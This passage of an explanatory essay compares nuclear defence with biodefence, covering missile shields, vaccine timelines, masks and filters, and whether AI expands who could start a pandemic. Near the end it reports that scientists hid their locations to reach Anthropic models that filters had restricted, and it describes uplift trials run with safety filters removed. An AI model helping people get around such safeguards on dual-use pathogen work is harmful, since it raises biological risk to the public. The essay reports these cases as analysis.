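Missile defence can still be valuable against a small attack or an accidental launch, when stopping one warhead might save hundreds of thousands of lives. CBO judged that its hypothetical system could engage everything a country like North Korea might fire, or a small Russian or Chinese attack, but that a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm it. Missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by lorry or ship.

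The programme's stated aims have become more modest. In September 2026 Guetlein said it would prioritise attacks by "rogue" states and "decapitation", a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The Pentagon wants a first version, built largely by connecting existing systems, in service by summer 2028 and the full version in 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of technology for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

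Congress had not settled Golden Dome's 2027 budget by mid-November. The Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion in one-time funding and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senators responsible for defence spending objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

### Shelters, evacuation and iodine tablets

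Civil defence tries to reduce deaths when a nuclear weapon goes off. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. People may have time to reach a basement, but far too little to evacuate a city.

Furmanski argues that only hardened underground shelters protect people from the heat, blast and immediate radiation, and only if the attacker does not target the shelter. This is true close to the explosion. Further away, an ordinary building can prevent burns and keep out some flying debris, although its windows become a danger.

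Buildings are more useful against fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind when a bomb explodes near the ground. As a rule of thumb, fallout's radiation drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so the level after seven hours is a tenth of the level after one hour, and after two days it is about a hundredth. People who spend those two days in a basement or in the middle of a large concrete building can avoid most of the dose. Furmanski calls protection against fallout "localized and feeble at best", which seems too harsh for a town 50 miles downwind of the target.

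Evacuation protects people from every immediate effect if they leave before the launch and go to the right place. This requires days of warning, transport for millions of people, and somewhere to feed and house them. A government also has to guess which places the enemy will attack and where the wind will carry the fallout.

Iodine tablets look the most like a vaccine, because people can take them before exposure. The thyroid gland absorbs iodine, including the radioactive iodine in fallout, which can cause thyroid cancer years later. A potassium iodide tablet fills the gland with ordinary iodine, leaving little room for the radioactive kind. It works best shortly before exposure or within a few hours afterwards, protects for about a day, and matters most for children. It does not protect against blast, burns, other radioactive substances or radiation from outside the body, and it protects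 only the person who takes it.

Doctors have much less opportunity to intervene after a nuclear explosion than after most infections. Koblentz notes that the incubation period of a disease, typically several days, gives them a chance to detect an attack and begin treatment. A nuclear explosion causes burns and crushed limbs immediately. Surgeons can treat burns, and some drugs help bone marrow recover from a moderate dose of radiation, so Furmanski's claim that nothing can reverse or ease the damage after a nuclear attack is overstated. But one explosion over a city could injure far more people than a country's burns units can take, and would destroy many of the nearest hospitals.

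### How other countries respond to a defence

A missile shield can look threatening because it might blunt a country's retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear missiles and its opponent's shield can engage ten. If the country fires all 400, the shield hardly matters. But if a surprise attack has already destroyed 95% of them, only 20 are left for retaliation, and the shield can engage half of those. Even if the opponent has no plans to attack, the country may therefore see the shield as a threat to its second-strike capability, and an obvious response is to build more missiles.

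The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and strictly limited their defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In a letter asking CBO to estimate the cost of Golden Dome, Senator Jeff Merkley called the plan a fundamental shift in American policy because it explicitly aimed to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* predicts that the plan will encourage Russia and China to expand their arsenals.

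CBO is more cautious, noting that Russia and China could already overwhelm the system it studied but might enlarge their arsenals anyway to be sure of keeping that ability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports another of its concerns, that a shield which deters small attacks might encourage large ones, since only a large attack could get through. These are forecasts about how governments will react, and CBO calls the strategic consequences unclear. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the US Space Force, has defended the programme by arguing that a government has a responsibility to protect its citizens from new threats. But a shield built against North Korea also affects how Russia and China plan, because they can't be certain that it will stay small.

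Civil defence can cause a milder form of the same problem. If a government evacuates its cities during a crisis, its opponent may conclude that the government is preparing to attack.

Vaccinating one's own population usually threatens nobody. It doesn't weaken another country's nuclear deterrent, as missile defence can, and it makes the vaccinated country less likely to export the disease. If R is below 1 there, a case from abroad leads to few others, and fewer travellers carry the infection on to neighbouring countries. This helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against smallpox in 43 countries, with a combined population of more than a billion, while they were negotiating limits on missile defence.

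### An attacker who vaccinates first

Vaccination would be threatening if a government secretly immunised its own people before releasing a contagious agent. The vaccine would then protect the attacker from the consequences, as a missile shield would after a nuclear first strike. Koblentz observes that an aggressor can vaccinate its troops beforehand and prepare for retaliation, because it knows what is coming.

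Secretly vaccinating a whole population would be much harder. With an R of 3 and a 90% effective vaccine, a country of 100 million people would have to vaccinate 74 million of them to reach herd immunity, without doctors, journalists or foreign intelligence agencies working out why. Blood tests on a few travellers could reveal immunity to a disease they had no reason to have encountered. Discovery would weaken the attack because, as Koblentz emphasises, biological weapons depend heavily on surprise, and a warning would give other countries time to prepare vaccines and treatments. The vaccine would also have to keep working as the pathogen mutated abroad, and the attacker's economy would suffer as its trading partners fell ill.

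A secret campaign limited to soldiers and officials is more plausible, but it would be hard to interpret, because a country that fears an attack has good reason to vaccinate the same people. The American smallpox vaccinations of 2002 and 2003 were a precaution against Iraqi weapons, but they came just before the United States invaded Iraq. An outsider could not have told from the number of doses alone whether the United States feared a smallpox attack or planned one.

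A government with defensive aims can remove much of this suspicion by announcing its vaccination campaign and offering the vaccine to other countries. An offer to share a missile shield is harder to believe. When Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

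## How fast must a countermeasure arrive, and when does it fail?

A government can vaccinate people in advance only against a disease it expects. When a new disease appears, scientists have to develop a vaccine while the outbreak grows. While growth is exponential, a delay of D days multiplies infections by 2^(D/T), where T is the doubling time.

The table compares a 100-day delay, a target the G7 and G20 support, with the 326 days the first COVID-19 vaccine took.

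| Doubling time | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 billion-fold | epidemic long over |
| 10 days | 1,000-fold | 6.5 billion-fold |
| 30 days | 10-fold | 1,900-fold |
| 100 days | 2-fold | 10-fold |

An outbreak that doubles every three days goes through 33 doublings in 100 days, enough to turn one infection into ten billion. It would slow down earlier because it would run out of people to infect. If work on a vaccine starts when 1,000 people are infected, and R is 3, the simplest model predicts that about 93% of the world's population would have caught the disease 100 days later, which is nearly everyone it would ever reach. The model assumes that people mix evenly across the whole world. A real epidemic would take longer to reach remote places, but it could be over in many large cities before anyone there received a dose.

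If the doubling time were 30 days, 1,000 infections would become only about 10,000 by day 100, and a vaccine could still protect almost everybody. To slow the outbreak that much, people would have to prevent a little over 60% of transmission, cutting R from 3 to about 1.1. They could do this by isolating the sick, wearing masks, closing schools or meeting less often.

A faster vaccine helps much more when other measures have already slowed the disease. If infections double every 30 days, cutting the wait for a vaccine from 326 days to 100 reduces the growth in infections during that wait from 1,900-fold to tenfold. If they double every three days, the faster vaccine makes almost no difference, because it also arrives too late. Nuclear defence has no equivalent of these measures, because nobody can slow a missile while engineers build an interceptor.

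### How quickly COVID-19 vaccines arrived

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. By 23 January the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, had started its first three COVID-19 vaccine projects, according to Gavi's *A leap forward in vaccine technology*. The first vaccine approval after large trials came in December, 326 days after the sequence was published. CEPI (2022) gives a range of 326 to 706 days for the vaccines it examined.

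A COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, whereas in 2004 Koblentz had put the usual time for a new biodefence vaccine at eight to ten years. But Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* counts 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths during those 326 days, and says both figures are probably too low.

Approval also came well before most people had any protection. The first person outside a trial received a dose on 8 December 2020. A year later, about 46% of the world's population had received two doses.

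### How many lives the vaccines saved

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that, if official counts of COVID-19 deaths are right, vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Many countries missed deaths, so the paper also gives an estimate of 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

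"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate how easily the virus was spreading at each point. It then reran the model without vaccines. Using excess deaths, it estimated that 31.4 million people would have died that year without vaccines, and that vaccination prevented 63% of those deaths. About four fifths of the benefit came from directly protecting vaccinated people.

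Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*, arrived at only about 2.5 million, over a period almost four times as long. They did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × vaccine effectiveness against death

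Varying one assumption at a time gave a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. When Ioannidis and colleagues varied two at once in the 2024 preprint, the range widened to between 1.0 and 6.0 million.

The gap is even larger when the two estimates cover the same period. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute about 1.1 million of their 2.5 million averted deaths to the time before the Omicron variant took over in late 2021, which is roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied. They blame the difference on unreliable epidemic models and on the high fatality rates and vaccine effectiveness that Watson and colleagues assumed. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that vaccines were 75% effective against death before Omicron and 50% effective afterwards. They also assumed that, without vaccines, only 20% of people vaccinated before any infection would have caught the virus by November 2021.

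Watson and colleagues' figure of 19.8 million is probably too high, because they assumed that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines. Many would have stayed at home more as deaths rose, and governments would have kept restrictions for longer. Ioannidis and colleagues left out any effect of vaccines on the spread of the virus, reasoning that protection against infection was modest and faded quickly. This probably makes their estimate too low, but it explains only a small part of the gap between the two figures, since indirect protection makes up about a fifth of the higher one.

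The estimate of 2.5 million may be too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that credits vaccines with saving 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories, and another that credits them with saving 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean. Together these exceed the estimate for the whole world, even though they cover shorter periods and leave out Asia, Africa and North America. The true number could lie well between the two headline figures. Even if the lower one is right, a countermeasure developed after the pathogen had spread worldwide saved millions of people.

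### What a 100-day vaccine could have done

CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024) estimates what this would have achieved in the last pandemic. In the model, vaccination starts on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's sequence became public. Each country begins 232 days earlier than it did and then vaccinates at its actual pace.

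If governments had kept the same restrictions, the earlier vaccine would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of the pandemic's excess deaths up to then. Lower-middle-income countries would have had 4.8 million fewer deaths, the largest reduction of any income group, since many had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have had 1.3 million fewer.

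Governments would probably have lifted restrictions sooner if they had had a vaccine. In a scenario where they lift them after reaching a vaccination coverage target, the vaccine prevents 5.8 million deaths and spares the average country about 70 days of restrictions. With unlimited manufacturing, better health systems and unchanged restrictions, the vaccine would prevent 11 million deaths. Barnsley and colleagues consider that combination unlikely, because such fast vaccination would encourage governments to reopen.

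The model relies on some generous assumptions. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* defines the goal as a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture by day 100, but the model has people receiving doses on that day. It also assumes that factories could have produced in April 2020 what they managed only in December. The virus in the model evolves as it really did, although earlier vaccination might have hastened or delayed the variants that escape immunity. Much the same research group produced the estimate of 19.8 million using a similar model, so the objections of Ioannidis and colleagues apply to this study too. CEPI helped fund the study, though Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it.

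More importantly, the model uses data on how COVID-19 spread in the real pandemic, when lockdowns and voluntary caution had already slowed it. It therefore estimates what a 100-day vaccine adds to those measures, and can't show what the vaccine would do without them.

To meet the target, developers would need to do much of the work before the outbreak. One approach is to make and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses, then adapt the closest one when a new virus in that family appears. Rwanda's 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus shows the advantage of having a candidate ready. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine, and that vaccination of health workers began within ten days of the outbreak's declaration. Developers would lack that head start against a virus from an unfamiliar family.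 Faster development also leaves less time to discover side effects, and CEPI says the target is worth pursuing only with the right safeguards.

### Stopping SARS without a vaccine

Isolation, contact tracing and quarantine ended the 2003 SARS outbreak by bringing R below 1. They worked partly because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. If health workers isolated everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appeared, only transmission before symptoms would remain. If that is a share s of all transmission, R falls to R × s, so the outbreak shrinks only if s is below 1/R. With an R of 3, less than a third of transmission must happen before symptoms. COVID-19 often spread from people who had no symptoms yet or never developed any, so isolating people with symptoms could not stop it.

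Contact tracing can improve on this by quarantining people before they become infectious. It requires a lot of staff, and the work grows with the outbreak. If each patient has 20 contacts, tracers would have to find 1,000 people for 50 patients, and about a million after ten more doublings. SARS also spread very unevenly, so many chains of infection died out by chance, leaving fewer to trace.

As Chyba and Greninger warned, an engineered pathogen could spread more easily than SARS. A natural one can too. The COVID-19 virus is a close relative of the SARS virus and spreads more easily. Tracing and quarantine are still worth trying at the start of any outbreak, when they cost least, but a government can't assume they will be enough.

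### The cost of attack and defence

Security scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given investment in defence. Koblentz judged in 2004 that the balance in biological warfare strongly favoured the attacker. He cited a 1969 United Nations study that estimated the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. The method behind these figures is unknown, as Koblentz points out, so they are more useful as a record of what people believed than as evidence.

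Koblentz's other comparisons have clearer sources. American intelligence estimated that Iraq's entire biological weapons programme cost $100–200 million. The United States had spent over $250 million on vaccinating its soldiers against anthrax alone, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of its 2.4 million service members had completed the six injections. A new biodefence vaccine typically cost $300–400 million to develop. Koblentz called these comparisons "somewhat crude" and did not know whether advances in biotechnology would strengthen the defender or the attacker.

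Developers have since produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. The comparison also leaves out much of the benefit of defensive spending, because vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance also help against natural outbreaks. Defenders face unfavourable cost ratios outside biology too. For example, Golden Dome's space interceptors would cost far more than the missiles they are meant to stop.

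### The fallacy of the last move

A vaccine usually protects against one disease, but an attacker or nature may produce another. Most national weapons programmes concentrated on ten to fifteen agents, according to Koblentz, yet some of the agents Iraq and the Soviet Union chose still surprised American experts. Defensive programmes tend to lag because they first have to find out what the threat is.

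Even the right vaccine may not work for long, because an adversary can respond to it. Chyba and Greninger called forgetting this the "fallacy of the last move." They pointed to published research suggesting that scientists could alter some pathogens to resist existing vaccines or drugs. The same research helps scientists develop better countermeasures, so the defender can respond too. Despite the risk of resistance, Chyba and Greninger wanted the United States to stockpile vaccines against the most likely threats, because removing an attacker's easiest options is worthwhile even if harder ones remain.

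A pathogen can also evolve to evade a vaccine without any adversary's involvement. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, and Omicron could infect many people whom vaccination had protected against earlier variants.

Evading an existing vaccine helps an attacker less when defenders can develop a new one quickly. When development took eight to ten years, the attacker gained years of advantage. A 100-day vaccine would cut that to months, which is still far too long if infections double every three days.

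Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, thinks AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses to evade current drugs, but can't invent an entirely new virus. On this view, a good defence depends on being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. That would favour prototype vaccines, which give developers a starting point but don't guarantee that the final vaccine will work.

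### Making, delivering and accepting a vaccine

In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants pointed out that pathogens copy themselves, while health workers often have to give countermeasures "one person at a time". Someone also has to manufacture each dose, keep it cold and transport it.

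COVID-19 vaccination worked well mainly for rich countries in its first year. By December 2021, about 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines fairly, aimed to cover 20% of the population in the poorer countries it supplied. It ran short because richer countries had obtained much of the supply and manufacturers failed to meet their contracts. Some doses arrived close to expiry. Watson and colleagues estimated that reaching the 20% target in every country would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries than vaccination did.

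These shortages can also harm the countries that have enough vaccine. If a disease keeps spreading widely abroad, it has more chances to evolve, and travellers can bring back a variant that the vaccine no longer stops.

Some people refuse an available vaccine, which can prevent herd immunity. Participants at the Livermore workshop described public trust in American science and public health as low. Trust is hard to build during an emergency, and the participants wanted health agencies to win local support for disease surveillance before the next outbreak.

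### Defences that work against many agents

Many of these problems arise because a countermeasure has to match a specific pathogen. Masks and air filters don't need to be matched, because they remove particles from the air whatever the particles contain. An attacker who alters a virus to evade a vaccine does not also make it able to pass through a filter. People can also use these defences on the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the cause.

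Suppose that everyone wears a mask that blocks half of the infectious particles in each direction. The particles pass through two masks on the way from one person to another, so only a quarter get through. If the chance of infection is proportional to the dose, masks prevent 75% of transmission wherever people wear them. But people take masks off to eat, sleep and spend time with their families. If masks cover the situations that account for 60% of transmission, R falls from 3 to

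3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 1.65

That lengthens a three-day doubling time to only about six and a half days. If cleaner air prevented a third of the remaining transmission, R would be 1.1 and infections would take about a month to double. A vaccine that arrived after 100 days would then be in time for most people.

Ventilation and filters can both make air cleaner. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of particles is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old. Raising that rate from two room volumes an hour to eight cuts the concentration by about three quarters, although it helps less when two people are talking face to face. Germicidal ultraviolet light has a similar effect because it inactivates microbes in the air. Conventional lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers usually direct the light at the upper part of a room. Newer "far-UVC" lamps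 use a shorter wavelength that penetrates the skin much less, but they can produce ozone, a pollutant.

Koblentz thought filters were very promising because they were not specific to one agent and could run continuously. He was sceptical of masks, which become uncomfortable, fit badly after hard use and interfere with speech. In a surprise attack, people would also need an instant warning to put them on, which no detector could provide. That objection is much weaker for a contagious agent, because most victims would catch it from other people after the outbreak had become known. Koblentz favoured building systems that keep a cloud of germs outside, but during an epidemic the source is often a person in the same room, so a building has to clean its indoor air as well.

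How well these defences work still depends on how a disease spreads. Filters do nothing against an infection that people catch from food, mosquito bites or sex. Measuring how many particles a filter removes is also much easier than predicting how far filters would lower R across a city, where many infections happen at home.

Drugs that work against many pathogens are a less certain option. A single antibiotic can treat several bacterial diseases, but Koblentz noted in 2004 that few viral infections had effective treatments. Viruses use the patient's own cells to reproduce, which leaves fewer targets a drug can attack without harming the patient. Pathogens can also evolve resistance to a drug, or an attacker might select for it, so relying on a broad-spectrum drug carries more risk of the fallacy of the last move than relying on masks does.

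Recent policy proposals combine the two approaches. In August 2026, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommended investing in protective equipment, tests and drugs that the United States could distribute quickly, along with prototype vaccines and adaptable ways of making them. According to the Livermore workshop summary, the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available, but nobody has yet combined them into a working system.

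### American vaccine programmes since 2025

The United States has since cut some of the research that would speed up vaccine development. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making part of a virus, and developers can adapt it to a new virus largely by changing those instructions. The first COVID-19 vaccine approved after large trials was an mRNA vaccine.

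Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. COVID-19 vaccines did lose much of their ability to prevent infection, but they protected far better against death, which is what both estimates of lives saved measure. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk. The number of deaths it causes will depend on whether private companies and other governments replace the funding, and on what kind of pandemic comes next.

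Decisions elsewhere in the system have been mixed. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a federal court blocked Kennedy's moves to overhaul vaccine policy, while a government advisory panel weakened its recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. Another panel unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna, a leading maker of mRNA vaccines. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the country's main funder of infectious disease research, told staff to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website.

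The federal government has also wound down several biosecurity bodies, including the White House office that coordinated them, and has left the World Health Organization. The U.S. National Biodefense Strategy was still in force when the Livermore workshop met in March 2026, but participants worried about whether the government would carry it out. They thought the United States had the scientific tools to respond quickly to an outbreak but lacked the political will to maintain the institutions that would use them.

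## Who could start a biological catastrophe, and is AI adding to their number?

Masks, filters and vaccines work the same way whoever started an outbreak, but preventing one depends on knowing who might start it. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A government that fears a nuclear attack therefore has a short list of other governments to watch and negotiate with. No such list exists for pandemics, which can come from nature, a laboratory accident, a state or a small group.

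### What has killed people so far

The table gives a major example from each source, with the atomic bombings for comparison. Several of the death tolls are rough estimates.

| Source | Example | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Influenza pandemic of 1918–20 | about 50 million |
| Laboratory or vaccine trial (probable) | Influenza pandemic of 1977 | perhaps 700,000 |
| State attack | Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War | uncertain, perhaps hundreds of thousands |
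| Individual or small group | Anthrax letters of 2001 | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 |

Natural diseases have killed far more people than all the other sources combined. The origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic is less certain. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza normally changes a great deal over that many years, so it had probably been kept in a freezer and then escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. COVID-19 could belong in either of the first two rows, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, then accidents have killed millions of people.

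*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) identifies Japan's attacks as the only large-scale use of biological weapons in war. No small group has ever killed on that scale with a pathogen, but that could soon change because more people are acquiring the means.

### Cheaper tools and AI-designed viruses

Chyba and Greninger predicted in 2004 that biology's hard steps would become easier, and many have. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Five student teams entered iGEM, a genetic engineering competition, in 2004, and more than 300 now enter each year.

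AI design tools have made some of this work much more efficient. Kaelber, who uses them in bioengineering, gives the example of designing a protein that sticks to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. For an even chance of finding one that worked, a team would have had to test about 700 designs at the older rate and only one at the newer rate. Kaelber expects the team and budget needed to produce a virus with new properties to keep shrinking, but thinks the same tools will deliver cures before they do harm. The tools also can't supply the materials for this work.

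In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced the first complete viral genomes designed by AI. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues describe new versions of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the AI models produced nearly 300 candidates, of which 16 worked. These viruses could kill *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus, so they might lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

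None of the 16 is a threat to people, and the team had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this precaution but warned that other people could partly undo it. They consider it an open question how easily, and to what extent, someone could do so.

Experts also differ on how novel the designs are. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a professor of synthetic genomics, called them an important milestone because AI had moved from predicting genetic sequences to generating whole genomes that function. Oliver Crook, a researcher at Oxford, thinks they still closely resemble natural viruses, according to *用AI造出新病毒意味着什么？*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team started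 from one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology, whose genome has about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the COVID-19 virus. The experiment shows that AI can design a small working virus close to a known one, but not whether it could do the same for a virus that infects people.

### How AI companies rate their own models

Chatbots could also add to the number of capable people by advising those who lack training. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 it gave this rating to a model that could act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the decision as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence. By July 2026 the company was treating all three models in a new family as High, including a low-cost one, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

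Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones, though the company calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could considerably help a well-resourced attacker. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for the next version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion rests mostly on tests by human experts, with less support from automated tests.

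In each case a company is judging its own product. A precautionary rating means the company could not rule out the danger, which is weaker than evidence that a novice could succeed.

### Scientists who hid where they were

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. It withholds their names and countries. All were working scientists or the services that supplied them, and they had concealed their location because Anthropic does not offer its models where they live.

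The first case began when Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work at a military institute that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this researcher on the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. A third user took about an hour to have a much stronger model draft an entire grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades the immune system. The other two cases concerned toxins, which are not contagious.

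Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Much the same research could lead to a vaccine. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

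When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The finding is useful evidence that state-backed scientists want American AI models and will go to some trouble to get them. These users already had training and, in several cases, access to specialised laboratories, so AI may speed up their work without adding to the number of people who can do it. The finding is therefore weak evidence about terrorists or novices.

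### Aum Shinrikyo and the problem of hands-on skill

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a biological programme led by a former graduate student in virology. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain came from an animal vaccine and could not cause the disease. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed. Its attacks killed people only after it turned to chemical weapons, most notoriously when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

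Scholars often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't easily get from a book. Cross and Carus cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who both argue that the need for tacit knowledge and the way scientific institutions work make biological weapons harder to develop than the published science suggests. A weapons programme also needs money, equipment and an organisation that can keep a team together for years.

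Aum is an imperfect example of this, however, because using a harmless strain was a factual mistake that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. AI could help attackers a good deal if they mostly fail through such mistakes, but it should help much less if they fail because they lack hands-on practice.

### Testing novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group was taught how to do the work.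 Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, which was how many people completed all three tasks at the core of the process. With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

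Some other results favoured AI. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis of all the tasks together, not planned in advance, estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands.

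The trial was too small for such a difficult process. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit large enough to matter.

It is also hard to say which way the artificial setting biased the result. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be much harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though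 funders had no authority over the design.

AI appears to help far more with problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, and people spent up to 13 hours on the longest. AI alone often did better than the novices using it, which suggests that they didn't use it as well as they could have. Hong and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the laboratory, where beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

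On these results, hands-on skill is still a real barrier, though a lower one than many people assume. Nine beginners completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. In October 2025, Cross and Carus could reasonably describe AI's effect on novices as "untested and unproven". The evidence since then points to a modest benefit in the laboratory from models that are now well out of date. AI systems have also begun to operate specialised biological software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such combinations may have abilities that testing each part separately would miss, and neither study measured those abilities.

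### Who would want to start a pandemic?

A group capable of a biological attack must also want to carry one out. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants in the March 2026 workshop at Livermore thought some large terrorist groups could develop biological weapons but almost none intended to. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that everyone attributes to them. An outbreak starts slowly, may look natural and brings the attackers little publicity, so explosives suit them better.

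The participants made an exception for apocalyptic groups, which may want mass death for its own sake, but considered them too few and too small to develop such a weapon. One participant thought that only one such group, the Rajneeshee commune, had ever carried out a successful biological attack. In 1984 it contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill, though nobody died. It was far smaller than a pandemic, but it shows that a group can have an ordinary political reason to cause disease in secret.

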